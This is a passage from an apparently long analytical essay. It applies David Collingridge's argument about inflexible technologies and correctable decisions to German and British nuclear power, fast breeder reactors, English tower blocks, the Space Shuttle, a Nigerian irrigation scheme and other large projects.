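Whether Germany should have built its reactors is a separate question from whether it should have closed them. Reactors are expensive to build, which is a reason to hesitate beforehand, but once they are built the remaining costs are low enough to justify running them. Britain's experience was similar. In *The Economics of Nuclear Power in the United Kingdom*, Kirwan judged the gas-cooled reactors a disappointing investment, but found that they supplied some of the cheapest power on the network and that the country should run them for as long as it could.

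On the available estimates, closing sound reactors before coal plants was probably a mistake. Collingridge's principles support this view. A government that keeps a reactor running for another year can still close it the next, and Germany took eight out of service almost at once in 2011. Closure is harder to undo, because staff leave and the owners begin to dismantle the plant. But no later decision can reverse an accident, so someone who thinks a serious one is likely has good reason to accept the drawbacks of closing early.

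### What governments wanted from reactors

Collingridge wrote as if governments had chosen nuclear power without noticing how inflexible it was. Brian Martin, a social scientist then at the Australian National University, objected in 1984 that governments had noticed, and that the inflexibility was part of the attraction. He argued that large, expensive stations suited central state control, and that their dependence on experts and special infrastructure would provide lasting work for the experts and administrators who advised governments. If Martin is right, telling a government that reactors are inflexible is unlikely to deter it.

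British history gives Collingridge a good deal of support. Calder Hall, the country's first nuclear power station, also made plutonium for bombs. Labour ministers backed the AGR in the 1960s because they wanted a reactor to export, and the chancellor, James Callaghan, overrode his own officials because he feared spoiling the sales effort. In 1978 the energy secretary, Tony Benn, ordered two more AGR stations to protect jobs in turbine and boiler works. Margaret Thatcher's government valued reactors as a way to weaken the coal miners' union. *Understanding the Intensity of UK Policy Commitments to Nuclear Power* (Cox, Johnstone and Stirling, 2016) links Britain's more recent commitment to nuclear power with a perceived need to keep up the skills for nuclear submarines.

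None of these aims required the electricity to be cheap, so evidence that it was expensive did not settle the matter. American utilities had fewer such aims and more to lose, and many of them stopped building nuclear stations. When Thatcher's government tried to sell the British electricity industry in 1989, it had to withdraw the nuclear stations from the sale because investors would not take on their costs. Inflexibility does deter people who expect to pay for it themselves. Martin's objection is strongest where a government can pass the cost to taxpayers or to customers who have no other supplier.

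### Hinkley Point C, Sizewell C and small reactors

Britain is now building two stations of the type that took seventeen years at Flamanville. Each has two reactors of about 1,600 megawatts, more than twice the size of those ordered for Dungeness B. EDF decided in 2016 to build Hinkley Point C for £18 billion in 2015 prices and to open it in 2025. By January 2024, the estimate had risen to £31-34 billion, with completion expected between 2029 and 2031, according to The Construction Index's *Hinkley Point C costs rise another £5bn at least* (2024). The predicted cost has since reached £35 billion, or almost £49 billion in 2025 prices.

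In July 2025 the government approved Sizewell C, a near copy of Hinkley Point C, and became its largest shareholder. Electricity customers help pay for the plant during construction, which reduces the interest but also moves part of the risk of overruns to them, and they cannot refuse it. The target cost is £38.2 billion in 2024 prices, which the government describes as about 20% less than Hinkley Point C. Stop Sizewell C's *Sizewell C the Unanswered Questions* (2026) points out that the comparison is with Hinkley's current cost. The target is equivalent to about £28.4 billion in 2015 prices, 58% above what EDF first expected Hinkley to cost.

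As in 1967, Britain has ordered the next station, at Sizewell, before the first one, at Hinkley, works. The risk is smaller this time because reactors of this type already run in China, Finland and France, and because EDF kept its costs down in the 1970s by copying a design. But copying saves money only if the design stays the same, so a fault found at Hinkley may already be part of Sizewell.

Supporters of small modular reactors propose to avoid this by making reactors in factories. The term usually means a reactor of up to about 300 megawatts, although the Rolls-Royce design that the British government chose in 2025 produces 470. The government plans to build the first three at Wylfa, where the largest Magnox station stood. Koomey and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such designs by distinguishing between the savings from building a larger unit and the savings from making many identical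 ones. Solar panels became cheap through mass production, while large reactors relied mainly on size to reduce costs.

Small reactors do better on unit size, at least in principle, because a utility can add one at a time and stop if demand falls. But the Rolls-Royce unit, at 470 megawatts, is not much smaller than Dungeness B's reactors, which ended up at about 545. Lead time should also improve once a factory is producing a proven design. It hasn't yet in Britain, where the government expects the first power in the mid-2030s, about ten years after choosing the design. Capital intensity changes least, because the owner of a small reactor still spends most of the money before selling any electricity, although the sum at risk in each decision is smaller.

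Special infrastructure may become a bigger problem with small reactors, because the factory that builds them needs a long run of orders. Suppose a small reactor at first costs 50% more per kilowatt than a large one. If each doubling of total production cuts its cost by 10%, the top of the range that forecasters use, total production must grow to about 14 times its starting level before the small reactor matches the large one on cost. If each doubling cuts the cost by 5%, production must grow to about 240 times that level. A country that orders a whole fleet to bring the price down is again making one large decision before it knows whether the price will fall.

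The early projects have at least shown that utilities can cancel a plant before construction starts. In November 2023 a group of small utilities in the western United States did so with a plant of six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors, after the expected price of its power rose from $58 to $89 a megawatt-hour. Ontario went ahead in 2025 with the first of four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington and plans to finish it by 2030. It expected all four to cost C$20.9 billion, or about C$17,000 per kilowatt.

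## Energy forecasts and the fast breeder reactor

Supporters of the fast breeder reactor often defended it as insurance against a uranium shortage. Nobody in the 1970s could be sure that uranium would run short, but if it did, a country with breeders could keep expanding nuclear power when others might have to stop. Collingridge rejected this argument, although it resembles his own advice to keep future options open, and concluded in *Technology in the Policy Process* that governments should end breeder research.

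### How a breeder works and why governments wanted one

Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction but turns into plutonium, a good reactor fuel, after absorbing a neutron. Most reactors make some plutonium this way. A breeder makes more than it burns, because its plutonium core sits inside a "blanket" of uranium-238 that absorbs escaping neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and blanket and separates the plutonium for new fuel.

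In *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, a history of the main national efforts, Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010) estimate that breeders could get up to a hundred times as much energy from a kilogram of uranium as conventional reactors do. Power Magazine cites an American laboratory's figure of about sixty times. On either figure, uranium would last for many centuries.

Breeding works best with fast-moving neutrons, and water slows neutrons down, so designers have cooled breeders with liquid sodium. Sodium carries heat well but burns in air and reacts violently with water. It has to heat water to make steam, and only thin metal separates the two inside the boilers. Repairs are slow because operators may need months to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and wash out what is left.

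The breeder also needed more special infrastructure than an ordinary reactor. It depended on reprocessing plants, and on ordinary reactors to supply its first load of plutonium. France's Superphénix, the largest breeder yet built, held 5.8 tonnes of plutonium. Used fuel from an ordinary reactor is about 1% plutonium, so filling Superphénix once meant reprocessing nearly 580 tonnes of used fuel.

Fear of a uranium shortage went back to the Second World War, when American scientists doubted there was enough even for many bombs. *Framing Prototypes* (Jobert and Le Renard, 2014) describes how several European countries judged in the late 1960s that the breeder would soon be ready for commercial use, at a time when people expected energy to become scarce. The price of uranium rose from $6 to $40 a pound between 1973 and 1976.

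The fear of a uranium shortage was reasonable if the forecasts of nuclear growth were reasonable. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected up to 4,450 gigawatts of nuclear power worldwide by 2000. A gigawatt of ordinary reactors uses about 180 tonnes of uranium a year, so 4,450 gigawatts would have needed 800,000 tonnes a year. At that rate, all the reasonably cheap uranium that geologists had located by 2007 would have lasted about seven years.

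### The breeder as insurance

The argument for developing the breeder compares two choices in two possible futures:

| | Demand grows and uranium runs short | Demand stays low or uranium stays cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Develop the breeder** | Breeders supply the electricity | The development money is lost |
| **Do not develop it** | A severe and lasting energy shortage | Nothing is lost |

Suppose that developing the breeder costs £6 billion and a shortage would cost £100 billion. The breeder is then worth developing if the chance of a shortage is more than 6%. Under ignorance nobody can calculate that chance, but supporters only had to persuade a government that it was not tiny. The argument could therefore convince people who thought a shortage unlikely.

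The £6 billion is close to an actual estimate from 1984, when a parliamentary committee put the cost of bringing a British breeder to the commercial stage at £5.7 billion. Britain had already spent £2.4 billion of that. When MPs asked what the country had got for the money, Peter Hirsch, chairman of the Atomic Energy Authority, said it had bought expertise and "the option of having a fast reactor capability". He expected a fleet of breeders, starting in about 2015, to save several billion pounds compared with ordinary reactors, but the saving depended on uranium becoming more expensive.

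### Collingridge's reply

Collingridge objected first to the forecasts, which he thought were part of the hedging circle. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously. They then judge the harm of a mistake against that forecast, so any choice that might supply less electricity looks dangerous, and they build large power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the planners conclude that they were right. The planners therefore caused part of the growth in the table's left-hand column.

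The history of the breeder supports the first half of this account. The British and American agencies developing breeders also produced the most extravagant forecasts of nuclear growth. Le Renard notes that the industrial breeder projects of the early 1970s included their own scenarios of the energy future. The US Atomic Energy Commission published three cost-benefit analyses of its breeder programme. According to Cochran and colleagues, it got favourable results each time by making unrealistic assumptions, including about electricity demand.

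The second half of the circle is weaker, because generous supply can encourage demand but doesn't reliably create it. France had at least a dozen more reactors than it needed by the mid-1980s, and its electricity company encouraged people to heat their homes with the surplus. But in Britain and the United States, demand fell well short of the forecasts despite ample capacity.

Collingridge also thought the hedging circle led people to overlook cheaper and more varied hedges. The table has only two rows, as if a government had to choose between the breeder and doing nothing. A government could also pay for uranium exploration, insulate houses, or keep several kinds of power station in use. Many of these measures can be taken in small steps, and some are worth having even if no shortage comes. Genus and Stirling explain that planners who judge these measures against a high forecast of demand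 will think them riskier than building more large power stations, because the measures seem likely to leave demand unmet.

Stockpiling uranium could be a simple, cheap hedge against a shortage. Ten gigawatts of ordinary reactors need about 36,000 tonnes of uranium to run for twenty years. At $130 a kilogram, a high price for most of the past half-century, that would cost $4.7 billion, plus storage and interest. Britain reported spending $8 billion on nuclear fission and breeder research between 1974 and 2007.

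Collingridge's last objection was that the breeder was poor insurance because it would take too long to develop. A household can rely on fire insurance because the insurer pays soon after the fire. The parliamentary committee of 1984 thought Britain was only about halfway through a sixty-year programme of breeder development, whereas the price of uranium had risen more than sixfold in three years and fallen most of the way back within about ten. Even with a proven design, a country could not have built many breeders quickly, because each needed plutonium from reprocessed fuel. In 1987 France's reprocessing plant for ordinary reactor fuel could handle 400 tonnes a year, so it would have needed nearly a year and a half to extract the plutonium for one Superphénix.

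These objections lower the breeder's expected benefit. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 10%, other hedges would reduce its cost from £100 billion to £40 billion, and the breeder has an even chance of being ready in time. The breeder's expected benefit is then £2 billion (10% × 50% × £40 billion), a third of its cost. Without the objections, it would have been £10 billion. The numbers are invented, but they show that the case for the breeder can fail even if a shortage is fairly likely.

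Collingridge did not regard the breeder as a way of keeping options open, because he thought a large programme with a single purpose would crowd out other options. This happened within nuclear research. In 1972 Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee asked for $350 million to develop a breeder that used molten salt instead of sodium. The Atomic Energy Commission refused, partly because it wanted to develop fewer kinds of breeder and had already committed itself to sodium.

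### What happened to demand and uranium

The forecasts of nuclear growth were wrong by very large margins:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear capacity in 2000 (Atomic Energy Authority, 1975) | 104 gigawatts, including 33 of breeders | About 12.5 gigawatts, no breeders |
| American nuclear capacity in 2008 (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974) | About 2,000 gigawatts | About 100 gigawatts |
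| World nuclear capacity in 2000 (International Atomic Energy Agency, mid-1970s) | Up to 4,450 gigawatts | About 350 gigawatts |
| Commercial breeders worldwide in 2000 (André Giraud, head of the French atomic energy commission, 1976) | 540 | None the size of Superphénix |

The British authority called its figure a "reference programme" rather than a forecast, though it evidently thought the programme achievable. Reactors with a capacity of 104 gigawatts, running 70% of the time, would generate about 640 terawatt-hours a year. In 2000, all of Britain's power stations together generated about 375 terawatt-hours. Britain's electricity use peaked in 2005 and has since fallen by more than a fifth.

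The price of uranium had fallen back to $15 a pound by the mid-1980s. Mining companies had opened new mines for reactors that nobody built, and utilities spent decades using up the stockpiles. Later, Russia sold the United States uranium diluted from 500 tonnes of surplus weapons material, enough to fuel half of American nuclear capacity for years. Planners in 1975 could not have counted on this supply. The price passed $100 a pound in early 2024, but after inflation this was still less than half the 1976 price.

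Even expensive uranium would have done little to make the breeder competitive, because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. By Cochran and colleagues' figures, uranium at $130 a kilogram adds 0.3 cents to a kilowatt-hour that costs about 6 cents. A breeder costs at least 25% more to build than an ordinary reactor, which adds about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Uranium would therefore have to reach roughly $560 a kilogram, or $215 a pound, before the breeder broke even, and reprocessing costs would raise that price further.

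Some of the breeder's intended customers recognised this early. In 1974 Eric Carpenter, a physicist at the Central Electricity Generating Board, told a conference that introducing breeders as fast as possible would save at most 5% of spending on a nuclear system. This estimate assumed that breeders would cost no more to build than ordinary reactors, which he thought unlikely. The "severe shortage" in the table was in large part a shortage of cheap uranium, and nuclear operators could have afforded to pay more for it.

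### Dounreay, Clinch River, Superphénix and Monju

Macfarlane (2019), in *Fast Breeder Reactors*, counts 26 sodium-cooled fast reactors in eight countries, at a total cost of more than $100 billion. Most had operating problems, many of them serious. Four projects absorbed much of the effort in Britain, the United States, France and Japan:

| Project | Size (megawatts) | Money | Electricity | End |
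|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype Fast Reactor, Dounreay, Scotland | 250 | £2.4 billion for the whole British programme by 1984 | About 2.2 terawatt-hours in its first ten years | Closed 1994 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | 350 | $1.7 billion spent; estimate rose from $0.7 billion to over $4 billion | None | Cancelled 1983 |
| Superphénix, France | 1,200 | About $14 billion, including dismantling | 8.2 terawatt-hours | Last ran December 1996; closure confirmed 1998 |
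| Monju, Japan | 280 | More than ¥1 trillion | Very little | Closure decided 2016 |

The fast breeder reactor at Dounreay started up in 1974 and produced 9.9% of its potential output over the next ten years. Small leaks in the boilers kept most of the plant idle. The Atomic Energy Authority insisted that the reactor itself was working well, but the plant could not generate power reliably without working boilers. The Generating Board offered a site for a full-sized successor but refused to pay for it. In 1988 the government cut annual spending on breeders from £105 million to £10 million.

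President Carter tried to cancel Clinch River in 1977, mainly because he feared that trade in plutonium would help other countries make nuclear weapons. Congress kept the project going, and the Reagan administration revived it. By then some conservative groups, concerned about the cost, had joined environmentalists in opposing it. Congress ended the funding in 1983, after most of the components had been ordered or delivered.

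Superphénix stood idle for more than half of its eleven years. A tank used for moving fuel leaked sodium, air got into the cooling system, snow brought down the turbine hall roof, and courts twice cancelled its licence. Its electricity cost about $1.70 a kilowatt-hour, nearly thirty times as much as power from a new ordinary reactor. The reactor did improve, producing almost half its total output in its final year. A new government closed it, and not only because of its technical failures. The environment minister, Dominique Voynet, was a Green, and her party had put closing the reactor first in its election platform.

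Japan's Monju breeder reactor caught fire in December 1995, about twenty months after it first started up, when sodium leaked from a pipe. The operator's attempted cover-up did more lasting damage than the fire. Japan persisted with the breeder for another two decades, partly because towns near nuclear sites depended on government payments and partly because the breeder justified the country's reprocessing plants. In 1956 Japanese planners had expected commercial breeders in about 1970. By 2006 they had moved the date to about 2050.

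Some of the special infrastructure intended for the breeder outlasted it. Britain planned its Thorp reprocessing plant partly to supply plutonium for breeders, and opened it in 1994, the year the Dounreay reactor closed. The country now has about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, which the government decided in 2025 to turn into a form suitable for disposal. Those who made the insurance argument assumed that an unneeded breeder would at worst waste the money spent developing it. They left out the cost of guarding and disposing of this plutonium.

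### Russia, India and China

Russia has the best record with breeders. Its BN-600 reactor has supplied electricity since 1980, and the larger BN-800 joined it at the same site in 2015. The BN-600 had 27 sodium leaks between 1980 and 1997, and 14 of them caused fires. Its designers had put each boiler in a separate bunker and added a spare, so operators could repair one while the reactor kept running. This made the plant much less sensitive to error in Collingridge's sense, though Cochran and colleagues attributed its good output to operators' willingness to keep running it despite the fires. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the Russian chapter of their history, does not share their pessimism about breeders. Russia is also building a lead-cooled fast reactor and plans a larger sodium-cooled one for the 2030s.

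India began building its 500-megawatt prototype fast breeder reactor in 2004 and planned to start it in 2010. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026, and the Press Information Bureau's *Indigenously built 500 MWe fast breeder reactor attains first criticality* (2026) presents this as the start of the second stage of a three-stage national plan. India has little uranium but plenty of thorium, which it hopes to use in the third stage. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026), the reactor's estimated cost has risen from ₹34.9 billion to ₹81.8 billion. The plant that will reprocess the reactor's fuel is now due in December 2029, fifteen years late, and India cannot reuse the plutonium the reactor breeds until that plant opens.

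China connected a 20-megawatt experimental fast reactor to its grid in 2011 and later began building two reactors of about 600 megawatts each at Xiapu, on the Fujian coast. Outside analysts believe the first of the Xiapu reactors started up in 2023, but China has published little about how well it works.

None of these countries has yet shown that a breeder can produce electricity as cheaply as an ordinary reactor. Their governments have reasons besides electricity to persist with breeders. A breeder's blanket produces plutonium that is well suited to weapons. France used its earlier Phénix breeder to make plutonium for weapons, and India has kept its breeders outside international inspection.

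### Whether governments should have kept the option

Low demand alone would have made the breeder unnecessary, so its failure does not prove that Collingridge reasoned well. A fairer test is to suppose that demand had grown as forecast and uranium had become scarce in the 1990s. Britain would have had a prototype that spent its first decade at a tenth of its capacity, France would have had Superphénix, and Japan Monju, none of them ready to be copied in large numbers. His objection about lead time therefore holds regardless of demand. His objection about other hedges also holds up well, since exploration kept finding more uranium and reactor operators could have paid several times the usual price for it.

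The best case for keeping the option starts from the same long lead time. If a breeder takes decades to develop, a country that waits for a shortage will be too late. Skills also disappear quickly. The firm that engineered Superphénix laid off more than half its staff in 1985, and when the fuel tank leaked two years later, nobody left at the plant's owner could readily use the tank's electronic database. Breeders could also greatly extend Britain's energy supply. In 1982 the energy secretary, Nigel Lawson, told Parliament that they could get as much energy from the country's used fuel and leftover uranium as there was in all its economically recoverable coal. A large expansion of nuclear power to limit climate change could still make uranium scarce.

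This is a good argument for research, and Collingridge went too far in rejecting it. He favoured small steps that are cheap to abandon, and a modest laboratory programme is such a step. The £2.4 billion Britain had spent by 1984 would have paid for more than 200 years of work at the £10 million a year it settled on in 1988. The argument does not justify Superphénix or Thorp, which governments approved before any prototype had shown that breeders could run cheaply and reliably.

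American experience also suggests that a country can stop building breeders without losing everything it has learned. The United States shut its last large fast reactors in the early 1990s. The World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors* describes how newer American designs, including the sodium-cooled Natrium reactor, draw on what engineers learned from those machines. Natrium is not meant to breed fuel, so the knowledge has proved useful for a purpose the breeder's supporters did not have in mind.

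## High-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the Space Shuttle

In his last book, *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge shifted his focus from inflexible machines to the organisations that choose them, but he still argued against synoptic rationality. *Decisions, Technology and Organization* (Genus, 2000) quotes his description of planners who believe that, once they have followed the right formula, there is "no point in searching for mistakes".

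Collingridge's safeguard against such planners was to share power among groups that could each veto a decision. On his account, decisions go wrong when a few like-minded bodies can commit large sums and nobody else has a veto. Suppose a city's housing department wants twenty tower blocks. If the finance committee and the future tenants could each refuse, the department would probably have to start with one or two and let families live in them before it asked for more. If only the department, a ministry and a builder need to agree, and all three like towers, they can order twenty at once.

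### Tower blocks and the subsidy for height

Most English council tenants lived in two-storey houses until the 1950s. Councils then began to build tower blocks, and in the 1960s they increasingly used "system building", assembling the blocks from factory-made concrete parts. *Friends in high places* (Scott, 2020), a history based on ministry and Treasury files, shows that the blocks were expensive and that officials knew it, though many people remember them as a cheap answer to a housing shortage.

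The Housing Subsidies Act of 1956 gave councils larger subsidies for taller buildings. The annual subsidy for a flat rose steeply up to the sixth storey and then by £1.75 for each further storey, so the subsidy for a flat in a fifteen-storey block was almost three times that for a house. Blocks of ten or more storeys made up 9% of new public housing in 1953–59 and 28% in 1960–64.

In 1964–65 the average flat in a block of four or more storeys cost £3,159 to build, compared with £2,045 in a lower block. A 1959 Treasury analysis found that councils also paid more of their own money for each high flat, even after the extra subsidy. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy estimated that the money spent on municipal flats in blocks of five or more storeys would have built 37% more homes, and larger ones, if it had gone on two-storey houses. He thought, however, that London's high costs exaggerated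 the saving.

Collingridge's dilemma assumes that people know little about a technology's harms early on, but officials knew about some of the problems with high-rise housing before councils built most of the towers. In January 1954 a ministry memorandum noted an advisory committee's finding that high flats were unsuitable for children. In 1957 Birmingham's housing manager told a meeting of architects that 80% of prospective tenants would rather have a house.

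Scott's explanation is political. Cities that ran out of room could build upwards or put new estates beyond their boundaries, and Conservative ministers did not want Labour-voting families moving into marginal suburban seats. J. E. Beddoe, a senior official, wrote that the arguments for high flats rested "largely on political and social grounds". Large contractors liked towers because local builders could not compete for them, and four firms completed more than half of the system-built homes of 1966. One of Birmingham's contractors gave presents and hospitality to a list of about 2,000 people. When Labour took office, it at first pushed harder for system building, and in 1965 it told councils that their use of the method would affect how many homes they could borrow money to build.

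Other historians disagree about who was responsible. Miles Glendinning and Stefan Muthesius blame ambitious city councils, which wanted as many homes as possible on their own land. Scott replies that their study left out building costs and almost all discussion of corruption. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Labour councils also wanted to keep their voters, but Scott's files make it hard to believe that ministers bore no responsibility.

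High-rise housing fits Collingridge's claim about vetoes in one respect. Power was less widely spread than the separate decisions of hundreds of councils might suggest, because the councils all depended on the same ministry for subsidies and permission to borrow, and on the same few builders. Tenants had no say. But suburban residents had something close to a veto over new estates of ordinary houses, and their opposition helped push cities to build high-rise housing instead. A veto can therefore favour the inflexible option if the people who hold it object to the flexible one.

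### Ronan Point and the cost of repair

On 16 May 1968 a gas explosion on the eighteenth floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block in east London, blew out the walls that held up the flats above. One corner collapsed from top to bottom, killing four people and injuring 17. The block had been finished two months earlier. The builder said the blast had reached 600 pounds per square inch, while engineers working for the government estimated 3, about what an ordinary domestic gas explosion produces. The official inquiry concluded that a fire or a high wind could have caused a similar collapse.

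Councils then found at least 1,893 blocks that needed strengthening, with 127,585 homes in them. The work cost about £30 million, excluding lost rent and the new cookers and heaters that replaced the gas ones. That is £235 a home, or about 7% of the cost of building a high-rise flat in 1964–65, so the control cost of this fault was low. After a long argument the government paid half. The contractors paid nothing, and some earned more money by strengthening blocks they had built.

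Britain quickly stopped building towers. Labour had decided by 1965 that they were poor value, and an act of 1967 removed the extra subsidy for each storey above the sixth. The number of system-built flats in blocks of five or more storeys fell from over 20,000 in 1967 to 752 in 1971. Spending cuts after the devaluation of the pound and the partial collapse of Ronan Point contributed to the fall. The technology also made it easier to stop, because each tower took only a couple of years to build and a council could decide against another however many it already had.

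Towers were far more flexible than reactors in lead time and unit size, but they were capital-intensive and needed special infrastructure, namely panel factories. The ministry approved building systems as suitable for sixty-year loans, so a council that demolished a block after twenty years still had forty years of payments to make.

Correcting the existing towers took much longer. Many were damp, expensive to heat and unpopular with families, and strengthening the joints did not solve these problems. Newham Council repaired Ronan Point, let it again, and demolished it in 1986, eighteen years after the collapse. The workers who took it apart found newspaper and rubbish in joints that should have held mortar, even though the collapse had drawn engineers' attention to those joints. Manchester began demolishing the Hulme Crescents, a large estate of lower system-built blocks, 21 years after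 completing it. In 2017 fire-safety checks at the Ledbury Estate in south London showed that nobody had done the strengthening required after the Ronan Point collapse.

### The shuttle's promised flights

NASA planned the space shuttle in 1968 and 1969. The shuttle was to carry people and cargo into orbit, land on a runway and fly again. Woods (2003) describes a less ambitious option of modifying the existing Saturn and Titan rockets and the Apollo and Gemini spacecraft. Its supporters soon lost the argument inside NASA because the agency preferred advanced technology.

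The economic case depended on frequent Shuttle flights. A 1971 study for NASA by the economists Klaus Heiss and Oskar Morgenstern based its calculations on 514 flights between 1978 and 1990, or about forty a year. The reasoning was close to circular, because a low price per flight required many flights, and customers would want that many only if the price was low.

| Space shuttle | Plan in 1971–72 | Result |
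|---|---|---|
| First flight to orbit | 1978 | April 1981 |
| Flights by the end of 1990 | 514 | 38 |
| Flights a year | About 40 | 9 at most, 4.5 on average |
| Cost per flight (2010 prices) | About $55 million | About $1,200 million |

The planned cost is NASA's 1972 figure of $10.5 million per flight, adjusted for inflation. The actual cost is Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly's estimate for 1982 to 2010, which excludes most development spending. Most of the gap comes from the low flight rate, since NASA had to pay for launch pads and thousands of staff however rarely it flew. But Pielke and Byerly's figure implies spending of about $5.4 billion a year, so even with forty flights a year for the same money, each would have cost $135 million, two and a half times the planned cost.

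NASA had hoped to prepare a shuttle for its next flight in about two weeks. Its fastest turnaround was 54 days, because technicians had to check thousands of heat-resistant tiles and overhaul the engines each time. Texas McCombs' *Lessons Learned From the Space Shuttle* reports research by Francisco Polidoro that treats the design work of 1969 to 1971 as a model for inventors, because NASA's engineers were willing to go back and change earlier choices. Changes cost little at that stage, but the most important mistake, the turnaround estimate, could only show up in operation, nine years after President Nixon approved the programme.

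### Challenger and the dependence on one launcher

The shuttle had to carry almost every American satellite to get near forty flights a year. In 1982 the Reagan administration made it the main launcher for government spacecraft, and manufacturers began to reduce production of the older rockets. The Air Force spent about $3 billion on a second shuttle launch site in California.

On 28 January 1986 *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first seen gas damage to such a seal in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, and the evening before the launch several of them argued against flying in the cold. A presidential commission found that the country's reliance on the shuttle had put NASA under relentless pressure to launch more often. This reliance therefore made it harder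 to stop flying and fix a known fault, and worsened the consequences of the accident.

The shuttle did not fly again for 32 months. NASA had planned to launch the Hubble Space Telescope in 1986 but had to wait until 1990, and it could not launch the Galileo probe to Jupiter until 1989. The government barred most commercial satellites from the shuttle, and the Air Force never launched a shuttle from its California site.

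The damage would have been worse if the Air Force had trusted the original plan. In 1985 it ordered ten large expendable rockets as a backup, against NASA's objections, and the first flew in 1989. This is good evidence for Collingridge's view of power, because a customer with enough power to refuse the plan insisted on a backup.

The history of the shuttle's design fits Collingridge's argument less well. NASA needed the support of the Air Force and the approval of the White House budget office, so both had something like a veto in 1971. The Air Force used this to get a large cargo bay and wings that let the shuttle glide a long way to either side. The budget office limited development costs, and NASA gave up a fully reusable booster, which made each flight more expensive. NASA's *The Flight of STS-1* treats the technical choices as also organisational, economic and political. Bargaining between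 these bodies produced a single machine that had to do everything, rather than a series of small steps. Collingridge could reply that the three bodies were like-minded on the main question, since none of them was fighting for the cheaper option of improving existing rockets.

The shuttle had all four signs of inflexibility. It took nine years to reach orbit, NASA never had more than four in service, most of the money went on development and fixed costs, and the launch sites had few other uses. Correction was correspondingly slow. In January 2004, a year after the loss of *Columbia* and its crew, President Bush decided to retire the shuttle, but the last flight did not land until July 2011. The United States then relied on Russian capsules to carry its astronauts until May 2020. While in service, the shuttle did some things no other vehicle could, such as repairing Hubble's faulty optics in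 1993 and carrying up much of the International Space Station.

Heracleous, Wawarta and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Incrementalism as a Path to Strategic Agility*, describe NASA as later changing its approach gradually, which is closer to what Collingridge wanted. From 2006 NASA paid companies in stages to develop cargo craft for the space station. When one company, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise enough private money, NASA ended the agreement after paying about $32 million and gave the rest of the money to a competitor.

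### An irrigation scheme without water

Nigeria's South Chad Irrigation Project has the features that Collingridge criticised in large irrigation schemes. In the early 1970s, engineers planned to irrigate about 67,000 hectares with water from Lake Chad, using a long intake canal and large pumping stations.

Lake Chad is shallow, so a small drop in its level moves the shore a long way. The planners worked from the high levels of earlier decades. Drought then shrank the lake, and by the mid-1980s the water no longer reached the canal. The government had no way to bring the shoreline back. The scheme never irrigated more than roughly a tenth of the planned area. The main canal and pumps had to be built first and were useless without the lake, so the project had a long lead time, a large unit size, high capital intensity and special infrastructure.

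Local farmers coped better. As the lake retreated, many of them followed it and planted crops on the damp ground, a decision they could repeat or change each season. They didn't grow the wheat the government wanted, but they lost little when the water moved. In other parts of Africa, governments have repeatedly repaired state irrigation schemes, and most still perform poorly. Inflexibility explains only part of this, because bad management and a lack of credit for farmers are also to blame.

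### Large projects that worked

The subtitle of *The Management of Scale* ends with the words "Big Mistakes", and Collingridge chose mistakes as his cases, which limits what he can conclude from them. Suppose a researcher studies twenty failed projects and finds the four signs in every one. If nearly all successful large projects have them too, the signs don't explain why the twenty failed.

Genus saw that a fair test would check whether large projects succeed despite breaking the rules of trial and error. If they do, planners can take some comfort, and if they fail, the case for small steps survives. His own cases included North Sea oil and the Channel Tunnel. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has similarly told a UK parliamentary committee that people should learn from projects that go well.

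North Sea oil was a success for Britain, which produced more oil than it used by the early 1980s. A production platform is about as inflexible as a power station, and many cost far more than planned. The quadrupling of the oil price in 1973–74 rescued them. But the programme as a whole was much more flexible than its platforms, because the government had licensed the sea in small blocks and in several rounds since 1964, so companies could drill, find nothing and leave.

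The Channel Tunnel is harder to classify because, as with France's reactors, the verdict depends on who is judging it and when. A tunnel is useless until it is finished, and this one opened in 1994 at about 80% over its forecast cost, with far fewer passengers than its promoters had predicted. Winch (2013), in *Escalation in major projects*, uses it to argue that technical failings in project management do not fully explain such overruns. Informed Infrastructure's *Research from Saïd Business School shows how to slash the cost* lists it among the five worst cases. Its original shareholders lost most of their money, but trains have used it ever since it opened and later owners have made a profit.

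Some large successes are consistent with Collingridge's argument because their builders could add to them piece by piece. The same Oxford research puts the Madrid Metro among the best performers, and Madrid could open its new lines in sections. *Designing and managing large technologies* (2017) discusses four American projects that the historian Thomas Hughes presented as creative achievements. One was ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which began in 1969 with four computers. Another was Boston's road tunnel, which was large and expensive to change, and its cost rose several times over.

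Apollo is the best counterexample because it had all four signs and still succeeded. In 1963 NASA even abandoned the cautious practice of testing a rocket one stage at a time, and the first Saturn V flew successfully in 1967 with all its stages live. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, within President Kennedy's deadline. The programme cost about $25 billion, compared with an early estimate of $20 billion. An essay from the IBM Center for The Business of Government calls Apollo a unique, best-case example and describes the shuttle as more typical of government programmes.

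Collingridge's signs make failure expensive, but Apollo and the French reactors show that they do not make it likely. His argument strictly requires only the expense, though he often wrote as if he had shown more. Apollo also had the unusual advantage that Kennedy had fixed the goal and nobody had to buy the result. For the shuttle, NASA later had to guess how many satellites people would want to launch over the next twenty years.

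## Choosing correctable decisions: the method, its price and the objections

Nobody could have known in advance that Apollo would succeed and the space shuttle would disappoint, since both had all four signs of inflexibility. Collingridge's method is for people in that position. Instead of asking which option is most likely to succeed, they work out what each would cost them if it proved to be a mistake. His rules amount to a procedure with four steps:

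1. List the options, including smaller versions, mixtures and waiting.
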